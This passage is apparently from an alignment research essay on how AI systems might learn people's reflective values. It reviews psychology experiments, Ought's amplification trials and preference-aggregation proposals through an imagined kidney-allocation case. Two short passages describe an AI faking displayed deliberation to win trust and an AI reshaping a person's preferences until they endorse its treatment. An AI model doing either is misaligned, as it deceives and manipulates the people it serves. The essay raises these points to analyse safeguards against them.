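Defenders of long reflection also assume that people who think more get closer to what they value. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested something like this in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They gave 49 students five brands of strawberry jam that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

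Wilson and Schooler explain this by saying that people don't have full access to why they like something, so they write down reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, then change their ratings to fit. In a later experiment by Wilson and other colleagues, students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks afterwards. This experiment is closer to the question about values because it compared each choice with the student's own later opinion instead of an expert's.

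Both results concern a particular way of thinking. The comparison group in the jam experiment was also busy for a few minutes, so the difference can't come from having more time. In the 2000s, other psychologists made the bolder claim that people choose better after being distracted than after deliberating. That claim has not held up well. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested it on 399 people in 2015 and found no advantage for distraction. The kidney case also differs from the jam experiment because most of what Ruth needs is in medical records rather than in how something tastes. But if she had to justify her verdict in writing, she might overrate whatever is easiest to write down, such as years of life, which come as a number. It may be much harder to express why seven years of waiting seems unfair.

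Reflection could also change nothing. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy had an interviewer question 30 students about cases such as the brother and sister who sleep together, and challenge every reason they gave. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. If Ruth were like them, she would only use a year of reflection to defend her first answer. *Thinking Harder Won't Save You*, a researcher's column on reflective thinking, makes the similar point that analytic ability often produces more sophisticated rationalisation.

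Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) later found that many people don't believe the story's assurances that the siblings came to no harm. Those people do have a reason for their judgement, but the interviewer has told them to ignore it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2017) still found some participants who admitted they had no reasons and kept their judgement. But people in the experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene did respond to a good argument when they had time to think about it.

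Professional philosophers should show the benefits of long reflection most clearly, since many have thought about these problems for decades. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The order effects were no smaller in this group, even among philosophers who said they were experts on the topic.

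Order effects can also distort reflective equilibrium. If Ruth's first few cases happen to favour parents, she may adopt a principle that favours parents and then use it to correct her later judgements. The order of the cases would then have shaped her considered view, which she would defend with more confidence than a first reaction. However, the experiments tested fresh answers to a questionnaire, and the extra reflection lasted seconds. A philosopher who spent a month on one pair of cases could go back and forth between them until the original order no longer mattered, but nobody has tested this.

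### What people say they want

Philosophers' theories may matter in practice because many people seem to want an AI system to follow their considered judgements rather than their first reactions. In *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 Americans and asked them to imagine AI systems making life-or-death decisions, including which patient should get a kidney. Over 25% called it essential that the system decide much as they would "with sufficient time and information", and roughly another 25% called it very desirable. More than half also thought it essential or very desirable that the system correct errors and biases they would be prone to themselves.

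In another part of the survey, people chose among three equally accurate systems. One couldn't explain its reasoning, one reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A clear majority preferred the humanlike system for only five of 16 uses, including medical allocation and advice on moral dilemmas. People were least likely to care which system they got for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

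These numbers are weaker evidence for the reflective side than they seem. The survey didn't offer participants a system that copied their immediate judgement, so their answers don't show that they would reject one. The phrase "sufficient time" could mean an hour or a year. A thoughtful, informed person also might not share the participant's values. And participants took about 22 minutes to complete the whole survey, so they had little time to reflect before stating a preference for considered judgement.

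That last point has some experimental support. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, published in *Communications Psychology* in 2025, reports 13 studies, 11 with people and two with language models. *Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow*, an earlier version, lists 3,066 participants. Participants read short descriptions of people who solved hard problems quickly and intuitively or slowly and carefully, and rated how well each reasoned. They rated the careful reasoner higher at every level of accuracy, even when both were described as scoring 95% on a test.

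In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on a reasoner to get a problem right. About 77% bet on a careful reasoner with a very accurate record, and 22% on an equally accurate intuitive one. People still preferred the careful reasoner when they had only 5.5 seconds to give a rating while remembering a pattern of crosses. When the descriptions didn't mention accuracy, they rated the careful reasoner 1.89 points higher on an 11-point scale under those conditions, compared with 2.80 points higher when they could take their time. *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026) reports a similar preference among another 241 people.

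People therefore seem to trust slow thinking by reflex, whether or not it gives better answers. A system could exploit this by displaying long deliberations that had no effect on its verdict. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 rated the reasoners much as people did, so a language model that judges other systems' reasoning might be exploited in the same way.

The studies used problems with right answers, but people's preferences differ for other kinds of decisions. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, a review of research on how people think decisions should be made, finds that they favour deliberation for problems they can evaluate objectively and intuition for matters of personal taste. In *Deciding to be Authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) found that people also recommend intuition when a choice should reflect someone's true self. Across five experiments with about 2,500 participants, this held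 even after accounting for the effort of deliberating and how reliable people thought each method was. Making authenticity seem more important also changed people's views on whether to follow an expert or an algorithm.

Deliberation can even look like a moral failing. Oktar and Lombrozo describe a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which a hospital administrator has to choose between spending a million dollars to save one boy and spending it on other needs. He saves the boy in both versions of the story, but readers were much angrier at him when he found the decision hard and thought about it for a long time. Some of them might judge Ruth the same way, if they believed a decent person wouldn't need a year to see that the children come first.

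### Who should approve the change

A person who wants their considered judgement to count still needs some way to tell whether a year of thought has improved their values or replaced them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the later self the final say. They treat a person's preferences as something that changes during contact with an AI system. Let *τ* be everything that happens over some period and *θ*ₑ the person's preferences at the end of it. The system's behaviour counts as reflectively endorsed if

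*D*(*τ*; *θ*ₑ) ≤ *ε*

where *D* is how dissatisfied the person is, looking back with their final preferences, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Ruth's bad year passes easily. By the end she thinks that neither patient matters, so she has no complaint about the year that led her to think so. An AI system could satisfy the condition by treating her well, or by changing her until she approved of how it had treated her. Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone, however. They also limit how far the system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened with minimal intervention. If Δ(*t*) is the difference on day *t*, then both the total

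Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*n*)

and each day's difference have to stay below fixed limits.

This would catch many cases of manipulation but miss some kinds of drift. If Ruth would have drifted just as far without the system, the difference is zero. Because the formula compares average preferences, it could also miss the effect of a system that was equally likely to make Ruth care far more or far less about children. The total also gives little weight to late changes. Over a year, a difference of 0.1 uses up 36.5 units of the allowance if it lasts from the first day, but only 0.1 if it appears on the last day, just before Ruth gives the verdict that counts. The limits could also block an improvement, since a system that suggested a year on the ward might change her a great deal.

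Under the definition of value drift, the earlier self decides instead. A designer could also require both selves to approve. The table applies these tests to four changes Ruth might undergo. In the third, she begins the year convinced that patients born abroad should come second, and loses that conviction by working with them. In the last, she adopts a strict age rule because it sounds fair, then regrets it when she sees who it excludes.

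| Change over the year | Does the earlier Ruth approve, once someone explains the reasons? | Does the later Ruth approve? | Result if both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the younger patient for the sake of years of life | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Decides that neither patient matters | No | Yes | Reject |
| Loses a prejudice against patients born abroad | No | Yes | Reject |
| Adopts a strict age rule and regrets it | Yes | No | Reject |

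Requiring the later Ruth's approval allows the decision that neither patient matters, while requiring the earlier Ruth's approval keeps her prejudice and allows the age rule. Requiring both avoids the two clear mistakes, but it still keeps the prejudice and makes change difficult. Kanwal and Tran describe a stricter version, from earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, in which an AI system may only do what is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always meets that standard, and often few other actions do.

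The two selves give the same pair of answers about losing the prejudice as they do about losing all concern for the patients. A rule based only on whether each self approves therefore cannot distinguish the two changes, however it combines the answers. To distinguish them, designers would need to know how each change came about.

One clue is whether the later Ruth can explain her earlier mistake. This is Rawls's point about explanations that undermine confidence in a judgement. If she can show that her earlier view of foreign patients rested on a false belief about how often their transplants fail, the earlier Ruth may recognise the belief as hers and see that it was wrong. Kanwal and Tran's requirement that an AI system not increase a person's factual errors would also help, by counting against the year in which Ruth came to believe that real patients exist only inside a computer. But it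 wouldn't detect a Ruth who had all her facts right and had stopped caring.

Designers can also repeat the year under different conditions. If Ruth loses her prejudice whether she works on the ward, reads patients' letters or argues with colleagues, the cause is probably something about the patients. If she loses interest in the patients only when she is alone, solitude is probably the cause. As with majority votes, disagreement between copies would be a useful warning, but agreement doesn't prove that the change is good.

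Explaining the reasons to the earlier Ruth also has a limit, because words can't fully convey some reasons. The journalist Christopher Hitchens had argued that waterboarding fell short of torture. In 2008 he agreed to undergo it, stopped within seconds, and wrote that it was torture. He already knew that it was very unpleasant, and a longer description would probably not have changed his mind. If seeing a patient's despair on the ward changed Ruth's view in the same way, an earlier copy of her who only read about it might wrongly reject the change. The example also counts against equating reflection with time, since a few seconds of the right experience changed Hitchens's view more than years of argument had.

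It also matters which earlier self gives the approval. Suppose each month's Ruth accepts any change of less than one unit, on some scale, from her values at the time. If only the previous month's Ruth has to approve each change, her values could move almost 12 units in a year. If the original Ruth always has to approve, they can't move more than one unit, but Ruth may then be unable to follow a sound argument to its conclusion.

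In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati suggested a different approach, in which the earlier self approves the method and the later self reaches the conclusion. The improved self's verdict counts only if the ordinary person, thinking clearly under normal conditions, would care about what they would want after being improved in that way. Before the year begins, Ruth could agree to be guided by whatever she thinks after working on a ward, sleeping normally and seeing her friends, but not by whatever she thinks after a year alone in a room. This would rule out the year alone without anyone having to judge the conclusion she reached, and would let her lose her prejudice even though she would have refused beforehand to give it up. The approach fails if she refuses to work with patients born abroad, or agrees to a method whose dangers she doesn't understand.

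A one-hour limit is also a method, so a designer could ask the real Ruth whether she accepts it. She might want her one-year verdict used for rules about kidneys, which affect thousands of strangers, and her 20-second verdict for choosing a present for her sister. She would need to know what each limit tends to leave out, and someone would have to decide how long she gets to answer.

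## Building reflection out of many short judgements

Even if Ruth accepts a one-hour limit, she may want the system to act on what she would conclude after thinking longer. Designers can attempt this in several ways without letting any single copy of her think for long.

### Notes for the next copy

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a method called iteration, in which workers take turns on the same task. Each worker, *H*, has 15 minutes. With three workers, the answer to a task *x* is

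*f*(*x*, 3) = *H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first. They see the task, the number of turns left after theirs (2) and a blank note, and they write notes for the next worker. The last worker has no turns left after theirs, so they have to answer.

Suppose that all three workers are copies of Ruth and the task is the kidney question:

1. The first copy reads both patients' records. She writes that she favours the younger patient because of the children, and that someone should find out what seven years on dialysis means.
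2. The second copy reads that dialysis patients live five to ten years on average. She writes, "The older patient has three years left at most."
3. The third copy reads the notes and chooses the older patient.

Every copy makes a value judgement. The first decides that the long wait is worth investigating and doesn't ask how many years each patient would gain from the kidney. The second decides which fact to pass on, and the third weighs that fact against the children's needs.

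The second copy also mistakes an average for a maximum. Someone who has already survived seven years may live for many more. The third copy could look up the figure again, but she can't tell from the note that she needs to.

Reading and writing notes also takes time. If each copy spends five minutes reading and three writing, she has seven minutes left to think. Matching a working year of 2,000 hours would then take about 17,000 copies instead of 8,000. The notes would have to stay short enough to read in five minutes, however much the earlier copies had learned.

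Ought's other basic method is recursion, in which a worker can ask other workers smaller questions, up to a limit on the total number of calls. HCH is the version with no limit. The Ruth at the top might ask how many years each patient would gain, how the children would manage without their parent, and how much a long wait should count.

The last of these is a value question, but Ruth also makes a value judgement when she divides up the calls. If she uses 60 of her 100 calls on years of life and five on waiting, she will get a much more detailed case for the younger patient.

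Some errors are invisible to every copy. The copy who considers waiting time might give less weight to the older patient's seven-year wait because older people gain less from a transplant. Another copy might separately report that the older patient would gain fewer years. Both answers are reasonable, but the Ruth at the top ends up counting the patient's age twice.

Ought suggests letting workers revise any part of the tree later, and having someone reconsider the answers that depended on each revised part. A worker could also request a record of the whole tree and ask other workers about it. But a large tree is too much for one worker to read, so workers would have to check it in small pieces too, and might miss the double counting again.

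One defence of both methods is that a person who thinks alone for a hundred years also takes up one small question at a time, choosing each based on what she has already worked out. Dividing the work among copies therefore needn't change the conclusion. But copies can't pass on what they can't put into words, and a bad argument can still spread through their notes.

### Experiments on divided work

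Ought tested iteration on people in the autumn of 2018. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles, each spending ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In 48 hours of work, the players solved four of the 40 puzzles.

That is an average of only 72 minutes per puzzle, so many attempts may have ended before even one person working alone could have finished. The researchers didn't rigorously compare the results with solo work, and the players had little practice. The details of the attempts are more useful than the success rate. One chain of 41 players failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. One player remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole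 turn reading it.

The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding out how long dialysis patients live is a step of this kind, but deciding whether the wait is unfair depends on everything else about the case.

Ought (2018) tested recursion on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Groups of seven to ten people met for seven one-hour sessions and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of a question. They solved only a few questions. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided up, mostly because dividing them added work. Ought also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and became more hopeful about instead limiting how much each person could read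 and write.

Ought then had people judge answers instead of producing them. In experiments described in its *What we do and why* (2019), a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to work out what a critic thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and other judges assessed the replies in the same way. Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. On one question, 22 people completed 195 pieces of work over more than two months without reaching an answer.

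A simpler version did somewhat better. Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgements on arguments for 49 claims about film reviews, with each judge seeing one step of an argument. Judges who saw only the claim classified 55% correctly. Accuracy was 65% with supporting quotations and 69% with a further layer of argument. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the scoring rules for each version after seeing the data. The experiment also couldn't show whether the further layer helped.

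Some errors came from cutting up the text. In one review, the critic called a group of characters "kids" and "brats", meaning they were immature adults. The quotations made them sound like high-school students, and the evidence against this was scattered through the review. Cutting up a patient's record might cause the same problem if the unfairness of a seven-year wait were clear only from the whole story.

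Language models have since done much better on some tasks that are divided into steps. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a human developer designed the steps for answering science questions, which mainly helped models make better use of long texts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate model call for every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

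The researchers supplied the strategy, so each call had only to work out the next move. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million times. But voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose 40% of quick copies of Ruth give the verdict she would reach after long reflection, and the other 60% give the opposite one. Her reflective verdict wins 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and only 2% with *k* = 10, so requiring a larger majority makes the vote more likely to return her first reaction.

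Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this weakness in a puzzle that needs far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces, which takes 168 moves with 12 pieces on each side. o4-mini never solved this version when it made each move in isolation, and voting raised its success rate to 16%. Its errors were concentrated in a few hard moves, where most of the votes could be wrong. When the votes on a move disagreed, they had the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before. This raised the success rate to 56%, but cost more than four times as much as voting alone.

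Models can also learn to divide up work themselves. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), models trained to call copies of themselves solved 88% of the hard tasks in a text-based crafting game, compared with 20% for a model working alone. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), models often recovered after dividing a task badly, but the initial division still affected their overall performance.

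None of these experiments tested a value question. The reviews came closest, but the judges had to identify a critic's opinion, not give their own. The experiments show that short pieces of work can add up to a correct answer when one exists, but not that they would add up to what one person would conclude after long reflection.

### Combining what a person already wants

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a system that avoids long deliberation. It would collect the preferences a person has at one moment and combine them according to that person's views about which ones should count.

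The system would build reflection from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. Each compares two situations that the person pictures as differing in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Ruth has only a few of these in mind at any moment, so the system would have to ask about others, using brief hypothetical questions that don't take her far from her ordinary state of mind. For example, it could ask, "What if both patients had waited equally long?" It shouldn't give her a 40-page argument for ranking patients by age, because that might create the preference the system was trying to measure.

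The system would then group similar preferences, extend each one to cover every possible situation, put them on a common scale and add them up. In simplified form, the score of an outcome *x* is

*U*(*x*) = *m*₁*w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + …

where *u* is how well the outcome satisfies a preference and *w* is the preference's strength. The multiplier *m* comes from Ruth's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences.

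Suppose Ruth's concern for the children has a strength of 5 and her wish to add years of life a strength of 2, and both favour the younger patient. Her wish to reward long waits favours the older one and has a strength of 6, so the younger patient wins by 7 to 6. But Ruth also wishes that her mother's early death had less influence on how she judges strangers. If the system therefore halves the weight of her concern for the children, the older patient wins by 6 to 4.5.

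In this example, asking Ruth one brief question about her mother achieves part of what Brandt thought would take weeks of repeated reflection. But Ruth said only that she wanted "less influence", and the verdict depends on the system's decision to halve the weight. If the system had reduced it by a tenth, the verdict would still have favoured the younger patient.

The method protects well against value drift, because Ruth never deliberates long enough to change much. But it also excludes most of what she might learn by deliberating. Armstrong says the result is not a reflective equilibrium, and that a bigoted person would get a bigoted result. If Ruth is prejudiced against patients born abroad, the system would correct this only if the prejudice rested on a false belief or conflicted with something else she already wanted.

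She might also have a meta-preference for adopting any view that a good argument convinces her of. If the system followed this preference without restriction, it would bring back long deliberation and its risks. Armstrong would therefore accept such conditional preferences only when something short and unlikely to manipulate her could meet the condition.

Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to every situation. Wei Dai objected to this step. Dai values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one, so extending the preference to such systems requires solving a hard philosophical problem. Dai thought an AI system might learn to solve such problems if researchers made progress on metaphilosophy.

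The kidney case raises a milder version of the problem. Ruth's answers about ordinary patients might fit "more years alive is better" and "more years awake is better" equally well. The two rules give different results for a patient who will never regain consciousness, and her answers don't show which one she means. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to an earlier step, which connects a person's concepts to the world, and agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet handle it. Solving the problem in that earlier step would still require philosophy.

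*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises a related doubt about meta-preferences, because people often recommend ways of reasoning that would be disastrous if a system followed them. Ruth might say that medical decisions should rest on one simple principle, without expecting a system to discard everything else she cares about.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter suggested finding every reasonable way to extend a person's preferences, then asking the person about cases where the extensions disagree. The post's author replied that people give unprincipled and contradictory answers to such unfamiliar questions because they haven't thought about them long enough. The questions most informative to the system may therefore be the ones where quick answers are least reliable.

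### A conversation before the ratings

People might give better quick answers if they first spent a few minutes working out what they think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that uses the language model GPT-3.5 to guide people through this reflection.

The person first judges a few varied examples and explains each judgement. The model then guesses which features they are relying on and suggests others they might consider. After responding, the person can go back and revise their judgements. Next, the system looks for the example it is least sure about. If *p* is the probability it gives to the person approving of an example, its uncertainty is

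1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*)|

which is highest when *p* = 0.5. The person judges and explains that example too. The model then uses the whole conversation to predict their verdicts on new cases.

In one study, 21 participants judged whether a character picking apples in a simple computer simulation was behaving respectfully. In the other, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should endanger. The conversations averaged about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, and each participant then judged 50 cases, spending roughly 15 seconds on each. The table shows how accurately different methods predicted these judgements. The version without reflection used the same kind of examples and explanations, but the model didn't offer guesses or suggestions.

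| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Model with reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's judgements | 59% | 79% |

The conversation improved predictions by 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). For the car dilemmas, though, collecting 30 quick judgements worked better than either conversation and took only about seven minutes.

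It is unclear whether the conversation revealed people's values or changed them. Several participants in the first study reconsidered what respect meant after reading the model's suggestions. Everyone judged the 50 cases after the conversation, so if a suggestion had changed someone's standard, only the reflective model had a record of the change. Some of its advantage could therefore come from having influenced the person it was predicting.

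To test this, researchers could have a second group judge the cases without a conversation, and vary the model's suggestions within the first group. If Ruth's verdicts depended on whether the model mentioned waiting time or years of life, the conversation would be steering her. They could also ask her beforehand which kinds of suggestion she would accept. The study compared the predictions only with judgements made in seconds, so it doesn't show that the new definitions were closer to what participants would have endorsed after weeks of thought.

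### More time where the verdict is still moving

A designer could also ask the same question at several time limits and allow more time only when the answer keeps changing. Ought suggested something similar for iterated distillation and amplification in 2019, when it listed a project on deciding when to trust a fast model and when to pay for a slower, divided-up answer. An illustrative rule for Ruth might run as follows:

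1. Ask several fresh copies of Ruth to rate, in 20 seconds, how strongly they favour the younger patient, from 0 to 1. Take the average.
2. Ask another set of fresh copies, giving each five minutes.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than 0.1 and favour the same patient, accept the later one.
4. Otherwise, repeat with one hour and then eight hours, comparing each average with the previous one. If the eight-hour average also fails the test in step 3, report that Ruth is undecided.

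Fresh copies have no earlier answer to defend, and averaging their verdicts removes some of the noise. The time needed depends on how often verdicts change. In Evans's pilot on factual questions, between 5% and 13% of answers changed sides from one time limit to the next. Suppose 20% of value questions need an hour and 5% need eight hours.

| Time limit | Share of questions that reach it | Average minutes per question, for one copy at each limit |
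|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 100% | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 5 |
| 1 hour | 20% | 12 |
| 8 hours | 5% | 24 |
| Total | | 41.3 |

This takes about a twelfth of the simulated thinking time needed to give every question eight hours, but 124 times as much as accepting the 20-second answers. With five copies at each time limit, each question would take nearly three and a half hours of simulated thought on average.

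The rule fails when a verdict is steady but wrong. Suppose Ruth's average is 0.8 after 20 seconds and 0.75 after five minutes, because no copy has yet looked up dialysis. The system stops and chooses the younger patient. If most of the five-minute copies instead find the survival figure, the average might fall to 0.35 and the system would allow an hour. The one-hour average might then be 0.3, so the system would stop and choose the older patient. It would never reach the argument about years of life that changed Ruth's mind again during her year of thought. The verdict depends on when the copies find the survival figure.

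Pushkin and Abbé had a similar problem because their system also did extra work only when its quick answers disagreed. On the hardest puzzle they gave GPT-5.2, the quick answers often agreed on a wrong move. They raised the number of quick answers per move from 17 to 70 to make disagreements more likely. The model then solved the puzzle 80% of the time, but used about 21 times as many tokens as simple voting. Extra copies of Ruth would help in the same way only if at least some of them looked up dialysis within five minutes.

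A designer could estimate how many errors the rule misses by giving some apparently settled questions the full eight hours. Checking 1% of the questions that stopped at five minutes would add about four minutes to the average time per question. For 10,000 questions, that would mean 80 checks. If one in 20 settled verdicts would reverse with the extra time, the designer should expect to find about four reversals. The designer would then know that the rule misses errors, but not which of the unchecked verdicts are wrong.

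The rule also spends the most time on questions where Ruth finds the options nearly equal, since small changes keep moving her from one side to the other. Longer thought may matter little there. These are also the questions on which her views are changing most, so value drift is most likely. If eight hours of thought led her to stop caring about either patient, her average rating would move to 0.5, which favours neither, and the system would report that she was undecided, as it would if she cared about both and couldn't choose between them.
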